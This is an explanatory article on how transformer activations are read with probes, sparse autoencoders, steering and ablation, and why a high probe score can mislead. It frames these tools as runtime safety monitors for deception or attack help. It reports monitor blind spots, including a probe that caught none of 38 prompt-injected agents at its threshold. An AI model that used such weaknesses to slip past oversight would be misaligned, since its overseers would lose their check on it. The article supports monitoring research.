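# Reading a transformer's behavioural tendencies and risk posture from its intermediate layers at runtime

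## How a transformer turns text into internal representations

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model in use today. It produces text a small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes many long lists of numbers, called activations, that the user never sees. Activations carry information about the topic, the person asking, the answer still to come and, to some degree, how the model is disposed to act. This last kind of information interests people who work on safety because, if activations change measurably before a model deceives someone or helps with an attack, whoever runs the model could step in before the text is out.

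Any attempt to read a model's behavioural tendencies or risk posture from its intermediate layers has to start from their activations. A behavioural tendency is a disposition to act in a certain way across situations, such as a habit of flattering the user. Risk posture is a looser term that covers a model's attitude to risk, the danger of its next action and the likelihood that it will do harm.

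### One sentence through the network

A program first cuts text such as "The capital of Germany is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. It has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and 5,376 in Google's Gemma 4 31B, the model studied in *Before the Choice* (2026). At this point, the token "is" has the same vector in every sentence.

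The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B, and each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For the token "is", it computes a match score with every token up to and including "is", turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and combines information from those tokens in those proportions. This adds information from "capital" and "Germany" to the vector at "is". Later tokens contribute nothing because the model generates text from left to right, so they are not yet available. Each layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, each called an attention head.

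The feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds the content to add when a pattern matches. Factual recall seems to happen largely in this step.

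Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what was there before, so that for layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step)

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feed-forward_ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and whatever a layer has added stays until a later layer cancels it. A property that an early layer computes may therefore be readable many layers further up.

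After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The software picks a token, probably "Berlin", adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

The logit lens applies the final conversion early, for example to the vector at layer 10 or 20, to see which tokens rank highest. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 blog post, applies it to the Germany sentence. After the first layer, the top candidate was "nt", as in "isn't", which is a frequent continuation of "is". Around layer 11, fragments meaning "city" in other languages appeared. "Berlin" first appeared at layer 19, and its probability rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. It then fell slightly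 as more generic continuations ("a", "the", "home") became more likely.

The lens gives an approximate picture. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The other instruments below address the second limitation because they can be used to look for a property that no single word names.

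### Why the middle layers, and what it costs to read them

An intermediate layer is any layer between the embedding and the final output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites earlier work that divides the stack into four rough phases. The model first assembles words from fragments, then builds features of the text, then combines these into candidate next tokens, and finally suppresses what is irrelevant to the prediction. If that is right, the middle layers should hold the broadest description of a situation, before later layers focus on predicting the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports results consistent with this. On a standard collection of tasks that use activations as summaries of text, some intermediate layer almost always beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

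A neural network's layers cannot add information about an input that the input did not contain, but they can make that information easier to extract. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code both contain the lion, but a person can recognise it much more easily in the photograph. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted simple classifiers to the layers of ResNet-50, an image model. The classifiers' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because the layers had put the information into a form that a very simple formula could extract. A language model's activations are likewise a processed version of the text, and they are useful because they take less work to read than the text itself.

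Reading a transformer's activations takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that classifying one activation of H numbers takes about 2H arithmetic operations. A text monitor, which is a second language model that judges what the first one reads and writes, takes about 2PL operations, where P is the monitor's number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. For H = 5,376, a monitor of 8 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, classifying the activation takes about 11,000 operations and running the text monitor takes about 16 trillion.

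Copying numbers out of the model and running code on them also takes time. Khatri (2026) measured this with *Undercurrent*, an open-source tool for reading activations inside live systems. Running eight small neural-network classifiers at every generated token added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model itself needed. The test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. The percentage would be higher on a fast graphics chip, because the model itself would run faster, but Khatri had not yet measured it.

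### Directions, probes and interventions

A single number inside an activation rarely means anything by itself. Models appear to represent many more properties than an activation has numbers, seemingly by spreading each property over many numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space. How far an activation points along a direction measures how strongly the corresponding property is present.

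A projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. If activations had only three numbers and the direction for "this request is hostile" were (0.6, 0, 0.8), an activation of (2, 5, 1) would give 0.6×2 + 0×5 + 0.8×1 = 2.0, and one of (−1, 5, 0.5) would give −0.2. The first request is much further along the hostile direction. The middle number belongs to some other property, so it is multiplied by 0. A common way to find a direction like this is to average the activations over many hostile requests and subtract the average over friendly ones.

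In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that all concepts are best represented as directions from the weak claim that some are. The evidence supports the weak claim, but the strong one has known counterexamples.

An activation probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to predict a property. The standard version is logistic regression:

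p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned offset and p is the probe's score, a number between 0 and 1. Training means collecting activations for examples with known labels and adjusting w and b until the scores fit the labels. With w = (0.9, 0, 1.2) and b = −1.5, the activation (2, 5, 1) gives w·x + b = 1.8 + 0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. The second activation scores 0.14. The vector w is a direction, so this kind of probe is a projection with a scale and a cut-off.

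Khatri built a toxicity detector from 2,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not, using GPT-2's activation at the last token of each comment. At layer 6, the prompt "Thanks for sharing, the recipe looks great." scored 0.025, and an insult scored 0.991.

Probes only observe activations, while steering adds or subtracts a direction to see whether behaviour changes. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* reports a rough version of steering that uses activations borrowed from other words. By default, Llama-2-7B continued a sentence about the impact of artificial intelligence with healthcare, but it continued with sports when activations from "boxing, wrestling" were mixed in at layer 14. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Mixing "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" into a sentence about Germany at layer 14 produced Paris as the capital, while the same mixture one layer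 earlier produced only a remark about a popular city. These are single demonstrations, but they show why a change in behaviour is stronger evidence than a good probe score, since behaviour changes only if later computation depends on the altered activations.

Both methods require a person to name the property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features that researchers interpret afterwards. It is a network that maps an activation h to a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then approximately rebuilds h from z. Each nonzero entry is an active feature that can be inspected. Training minimises ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises active features and λ sets the balance. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. These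 labels need care because, according to Barez and colleagues, features can duplicate or absorb one another, and many may play no causal role in the model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a closely related method, with 30 million features, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin", although the word Texas is not in the prompt. When they suppressed those features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also report that their tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

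### Thresholds and error rates

A reading counts as an alarm when its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.45 catches one of the two harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the three harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm, while lowering it to 0.35 catches both harmful requests but keeps the false alarm.

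Most papers compare probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, five of the six such pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Khatri's toxicity probes reached 0.82 on the first layer and about 0.85 on the later ones, but the test was too small to show which of the later layers was best.

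A monitor with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would accept. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with text features on a set of high-stakes requests. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the real cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In a second test, on software agents that had received malicious instructions hidden in their data, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at its 5% threshold. Gao considers the second test too small to support firm conclusions. Even so, the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate is a better measure of an alarm than AUROC.

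### Reading while the model runs

Most of what researchers know about activations comes from offline study. They run a model on stored prompts, save the activations, and can repeat or alter the run. A runtime reading is a measurement made while the model processes or generates text, early enough to act on. It may come at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, or at each token of the answer.

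The arithmetic is the same in both settings, but the engineering is harder at runtime. Software that serves many users processes tokens from different conversations in one batch, and the mix changes at every step, so the monitor has to match each activation to its conversation. Khatri also found that, for some models, the obvious place to attach a probe in one widely used serving program gives the feed-forward output instead of the residual stream. A probe attached there would use the wrong vector but still produce plausible scores.

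Serving software also rounds numbers differently from a research setup, but this usually does not change a probe's verdict. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran 768 probes under different batch sizes and number formats on three open models. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. During generation, the rounding sometimes changed the words the model produced, and in those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed because the probe was reading different text.

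Only someone who has the model's weights and runs the computation can take these readings. That means the developer, a company hosting the model, or anyone with the hardware to run an open model such as Gemma. A customer who sends prompts to a closed model cannot read its activations. The customer could instead feed the transcript to an open model and read that model's activations, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* does in one experiment. This requires an extra run, and it measures how the open model processes the text.

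Probes are about ten years old. Alain and Bengio compared theirs to thermometers placed throughout the network, and made sure that measuring did not influence the model. Over the next few years, researchers used probes on language models to test whether a layer encoded parts of speech or sentence length. Work on truthfulness and deception followed, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. By 2026, probes had become a safety tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that now check for cyberattack requests in Google's public product.

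## Information about text beyond the next token

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious that its activations contain information about later text. Predicting an answer from the activations at the end of a prompt requires that information.

### The argument from next-token training

During training, the model receives a penalty at every token of a text, usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The argument that this produces information about the further future has four premises:

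1. The penalties add up over the whole text, so a bad prediction of the hundredth token costs as much as a bad prediction of the second.
2. Text depends on things that persist from token to token, such as the author's language, subject and purpose.
3. Two openings can make the same next token equally likely and still lead to different text later on.
4. A predictor that has lost the difference between two such openings will predict the later text worse.

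The best possible predictor therefore keeps all information about the past that helps predict any later token, even when that information doesn't help predict the next one.

Suppose that half the texts in a training set come from source 1 and half from source 2, and that every text is three tokens long. The first token is "a" or "b", and it is "a" in 70% of texts from source 1 and 30% of texts from source 2. The second token is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both sources. The third is always "x" in source 1 and "y" in source 2. After an opening "a", the best predictor gives source 1 a probability of 0.7. This estimate doesn't help predict the second token, and the second token doesn't change the estimate. But it lets the predictor give "x" a probability of 0.7 at the third token, for an average log loss of 0.61 nats. A predictor that had discarded the estimate would have to give "x" and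 "y" equal probability, for a loss of 0.69 nats.

The 70/30 split is an example of a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a formal definition. A summary b_t of the tokens X_1 to X_t is a belief state if, for every (bounded) function f of the later tokens,

E[f(X_(t+1), …, X_T) | b_t] = E[f(X_(t+1), …, X_T) | X_1, …, X_t]

Someone who knows b_t cannot improve any forecast about the rest of the text by rereading the earlier tokens. After the first token of the example, "Source 1 with probability 0.7" meets this condition, but "The next token is 50/50" does not.

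### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers trained in the ordinary way compute belief states. They generated the training text with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move at random between a few hidden states and write a token at each move. For such a machine, the correct belief after each token follows from Bayes' rule:

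η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states before token x. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that, from state i, the machine writes x and moves to state j. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Shai and colleagues' first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Repeated updating spreads these points into a fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 text and fitted a linear formula from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three correct probabilities. The formula's outputs formed the same fractal, even on inputs they had left out of the fit, and the shape emerged gradually over training.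 When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fit put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the formula had not imposed the fractal on arbitrary data.

In Mess3, though, different beliefs mostly come with different next-token predictions, so a model that computed only the next token might produce a similar picture. The second process repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reader who starts in the middle has to work out where in the cycle the text is, which gives 36 possible belief states. Many of these have identical next-token predictions, so this process can show whether a model represents more than the next token. Distances between the model's representations of these states matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than they matched the distances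 between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that the model kept information it did not need to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues could read this second model's beliefs linearly only from the concatenated activations of all layers, not from any single layer. The final layer feeds the next-token prediction, so the model can merge beliefs there that lead to the same prediction. A probe on a single layer, especially the last, can therefore miss information that the model has computed.

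These processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by using Google's Gemma-2-2B to generate about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text. At each token, Gemma was steered along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text alone and fitted a linear formula to predict the active direction from the model's activations. At the best layer, the formula's predictions were correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to Gemma's own probabilities.

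Most of this success does not depend on knowing how the hidden direction moves. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, still reached about 52% on the same documents, presumably because recent words reveal the active direction. The fit to the correct beliefs had an R² of 0.49 for the main model and 0.41 for the control. As belief updating predicts, this small difference disappeared in the text before the first switch, where knowing the ring could not have helped.

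### Looking back instead of storing

The argument from training has a gap for transformers. In the three-token example, a transformer predicting the third token can attend to the first one again, so it could work out the 70% at that point and compute nothing about the source at the second token. A recurrent network can't do this because it passes only a single summary from token to token. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical result behind their prediction applies to recurrent networks and only motivates a hypothesis about transformers.

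According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a transformer has no inherent pressure to compress the past into one summary, because it can look back at any earlier token. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor's last vector need not be a belief state. One proposed remedy is to train the model to predict its own next activation as well as the next token, which pushes its activations towards belief states.

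Ordinary training can lead a transformer to compute information that helps with later tokens. The computation at token 50 uses activations from token 10, so during training an error at token 50 also changes how the model processes token 10. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways useful information could end up at token 10. In pre-caching, the model computes something at token 10 that doesn't help predict token 11 but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the same information that helps predict token 11 also happens to help at token 50. To distinguish the two, Wu, Morris and Levine trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens could not change how the model processed earlier ones.

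The first experiment used a synthetic task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and a switch. It had to repeat x when the switch was off, and give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when the switch was on. Ten sines are hard to compute at once, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. The ordinary models did this, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. Their error was 0.1 or less. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

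On real text, the effect was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an average loss of 3.28 per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens at all. Most of the benefit of context therefore remained without pre-caching, although pre-caching became more important with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

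For reading activations, it makes little difference whether the model computes information about later text as preparation or as a by-product of predicting the next token. The model's ability to attend to earlier tokens matters more, because the activation at any given token may lack a fact about the coming text that the model will act on a moment later.

### Predicting an answer from its prompt

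Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for such facts at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced a single token of its answer. They trained small neural-network probes to predict six attributes:

- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which of five options the model would choose after first explaining its reasoning
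- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

Dong and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They discarded answers that gave the attribute away at the start, for example by naming the animal in the first two words, and balanced the classes so that random guessing would be right 25% of the time for animals, 20% for options and 50% for the two yes-or-no attributes. The probes beat guessing on all four. Their predictions of length and step count correlated with the true values, more strongly in the instruction-tuned models. Probes trained on one set of prompts did worse on another set for the same task but stayed above the baseline. Length and step count were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the animal and chosen option in later ones.

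Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a classifier that saw only the prompt's text might also do well. For example, a request for an essay suggests a long answer, and an obscure medical question makes a wrong answer more likely. Dong and colleagues did compare the probes with the models' own estimates of their answers' length. Base models' estimates barely correlated with the true length, and most instruction-trained models' estimates were only slightly better, still far less accurate than the probes' predictions.

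They also applied probes during the answer. Accuracy for the animal and for correctness was high at the start, fell in the middle, and rose again towards the end. A monitor that reads only one point in an answer could easily miss the points where probes are most accurate.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of the next paragraph, rather than attributes chosen in advance, from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break. One method copied the activations into a second run of the model with an otherwise empty context and had it generate text. The other mapped the activations linearly to a vector that a separate model could decode into text. They compared the results with the real next paragraph by converting both into vectors and measuring how closely these aligned, with 1 as a perfect match.

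| Source of the recovered paragraph | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty context, no activations | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty context | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from activations | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text, written again | 0.82 |

The activations at the break gave about as much information as seeing the next five tokens. They revealed the subject more reliably than the details. With the linear map, 76% of recovered paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. Copying the activations got the field right less often (43%) but recovered such details more often (15%). Pochinkov and colleagues note that a probe with enough training data can infer likely text from correlations alone. This can't explain the copying results, because copying involves no training.

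They also tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations at the end of the prompt, but got little beyond the general subject. In Gemma-2-9B, over 20 pairs of topics, text generated from copied activations had a similarity to the second topic of 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They could therefore recover little about the next paragraph until the model was about to write it. This is consistent with a network that can attend to its instructions again when it needs them.

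### When prediction counts as planning

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning", and Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this definition is too broad. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future tokens are highly predictable, and a probe could probably read "12" from its activations at "6", but adding two to the last number requires no plan.

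Hanna and Ameisen say a model does latent planning only if it internally represents a later word or concept and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier text that prepares for it (backward planning). A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may be doing only forward planning. A representation of Austin at the word "Texas" can cause the answer, but the model would write "is" after "Texas" even without that representation.

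*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar pair of conditions for sparse autoencoder features. Future-token encoding requires that the logit lens, applied to the feature's direction, ranks the later token among its top candidates. Precursor influence requires that subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. A feature that encodes the later token but has an effect only immediately before it counts as improvisation.

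Both definitions exclude the counting model. If someone removed a representation of "12" at "6", the model would still write 8 and 10, and then 12 by adding two again. Even if a different model relied on an early "12" to produce that number later, 8 and 10 would not depend on it, so there would be no backward planning. A feature for "add two" is a harder case, because removing it would change every number that follows. It has precursor influence, but it fails the encoding condition because it represents a rule rather than the number 12.

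Rhyme is a good test because a poet often has to choose the last word first. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end in "habit" instead. When Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, it completed the rhyme with "habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final word.

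The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When asked to sort pairs by their second element, it activated a feature for the "1" in `x[1]` several tokens early. Without that feature, it closed the bracket and never specified the sorting rule. Among 60 tasks that the model solved, the method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest undecided. The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some of the failures, the base version planned towards the wrong token, so instruction training seems to have improved the choice of plans more than it created the ability to plan.

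Hanna and Ameisen measured how planning changes with model size in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to write "an" because "accountant" is coming. In another, it continues a sentence about five dogs, four of which have left, where "is" is correct because one dog remains.

| Parameters | Correct "an" | Correct "is" | Features for the coming noun in "an" cases |
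|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | mostly fails | seldom active |
| 4 billion | sometimes | just below chance | far fewer active when it wrongly writes "a" |
| 8 billion | sometimes | always | far fewer active when it wrongly writes "a" |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always | many active in either case |

The features had a causal role. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. The small models gave the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog", so their trouble was not arithmetic.

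Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over longer distances. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so there was no clear backward planning. In ordinary prose, steering towards a particular word sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream", but even in the largest model, only about 10% of attempts gave a coherent text that contained the word and prepared for it.

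They also repeated Dong and colleagues' animal experiment. On Llama-3-8B, their probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) at nearly every layer. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one with those from the other. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. So although the probes could predict the animal from the activations at that token, the choice of animal mostly didn't depend on those activations. The wording before the animal wasn't specific to it either, since "a small, curious" could introduce a fox or almost anything else. Such a probe can still be useful for forecasting, but its success is weak evidence that the model has settled on a goal and is working towards it.

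Ordinary training may limit planning. There, the model always continues from the real text, so if it fails to predict "an", the next step supplies "an" anyway and the mistake is penalised only once. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, where an early mistake affects everything that follows, may be under more pressure to plan.

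## The difference between information that can be read and information the model uses

Hanna and Ameisen's animal probes predicted a choice that mostly did not depend on the activations they read. A good probe score can therefore support less than it seems to, and it helps to separate three claims of increasing strength:

- A property can be decoded from an activation if a classifier that sees only the activation predicts the property better than chance on new examples.
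- The model represents the property if the activation carries information about the property itself, and not just about something that accompanied it in the examples.
- The model uses the property if later computation depends on that information, so that changing it changes the output.

A probe trained to detect hostile requests may do very well by detecting capital letters if most of the hostile requests in its training set are in capitals. Hostility is then decodable. If the probe still works on lower-case requests in unfamiliar wording, the model probably represents hostility. Even then, the model might answer hostile and friendly requests in the same way. It uses the information only if moving the activation along the hostile direction changes the answer.

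Some philosophers define "represents" more strictly. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The last condition helps to explain mistakes, such as when a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but does not require the possibility of misrepresentation. Under Harding's definition, a model cannot represent a property without using the information about it. The weaker definition above is useful because an experiment can show that a model represents a property before anyone has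 tested whether the model uses that information.

### Why a high probe score can mislead

A linear probe on activations of H numbers has H weights, w, and one offset, b. For each training example with activation x, the label determines whether w·x + b must be positive or negative. With H + 1 examples or fewer, the probe can fit any set of labels unless the activations happen to line up. For example, suppose the activations have three numbers and the four examples (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the arbitrary labels yes, no, no, yes. The weights w = (−2, −2, 0) and offset b = 1 give 1, −1, −1 and 1, which match all four labels. Other weights and offsets fit the other fifteen ways of labelling these examples.

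Probes often have few training examples relative to the size of the activations. *Before the Choice* trained a probe on 2,625 cases, with 5,376 numbers in each activation. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked small training sets from six datasets at 28 layers each. A linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 dataset-layer pairs.

Testing a probe on examples left out of training exposes one that has fitted random labels, because its accuracy falls to chance. It does not expose a shortcut that works equally well on those examples, such as memorising words that appear in both sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for such memorisation. Their probes assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. For the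 control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as tag 17. A probe can get these right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
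| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same network reached 92.8% on meaningless labels. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

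*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The ideal probe for the control task therefore only memorises, and a probe could have low selectivity while still reading grammar correctly. One way to avoid this problem is to design the control around the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer in another run. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The real probes beat control probes, whose labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama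 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

In some datasets the shortcut and the property coincide completely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues probed Qwen3-14B for whether a problem called for deduction, induction or abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation). The 250 problems of each type came from a different benchmark, and the probe was right every time at layer 32. They then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is about chance.

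Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting format and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained. This conclusion is only partly supported, because each benchmark supplied one type of reasoning, so subtracting the benchmark's identity necessarily subtracted the reasoning type too. Neither the original 100% accuracy nor the fall to chance is therefore evidence about whether separate reasoning modes exist.

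Probes don't always depend on surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text.

### Information the model has no need for

A probe can pass all these checks and still read information the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it was useless for the task. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences in which it did vary. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained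 on the same amount of ordinary data.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, which was still above the 50% baseline and again nearly the same for both kinds of training.

They also built an artificial task in which the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, so it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information. None of these networks were transformers, but there is little reason to expect transformers to discard more irrelevant information, since the residual stream keeps unused information by default.

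### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information, for example by ablation, which removes it. To ablate a direction d of length one, they replace the activation h with h − (h·d)d and let the model continue. With the earlier hostile direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation (2, 5, 1), the projection is 2.0, so the activation becomes (0.8, 5, −0.6) and its projection falls to zero. They then remove random directions for comparison, because almost any damage can lower performance.

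Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read the number of open brackets (the depth) with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on those versions. Stopping the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when attention to a random position was blocked instead.

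These models do appear to use depth in at least some cases. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors behind attention's match scores and found that depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends. If an ablation has no effect, the model may still have used the information earlier or hold another copy, because the ablation covers only one place in the network. When there is an effect, it may have occurred because the ablation pushed the activation into a state that never occurs naturally.

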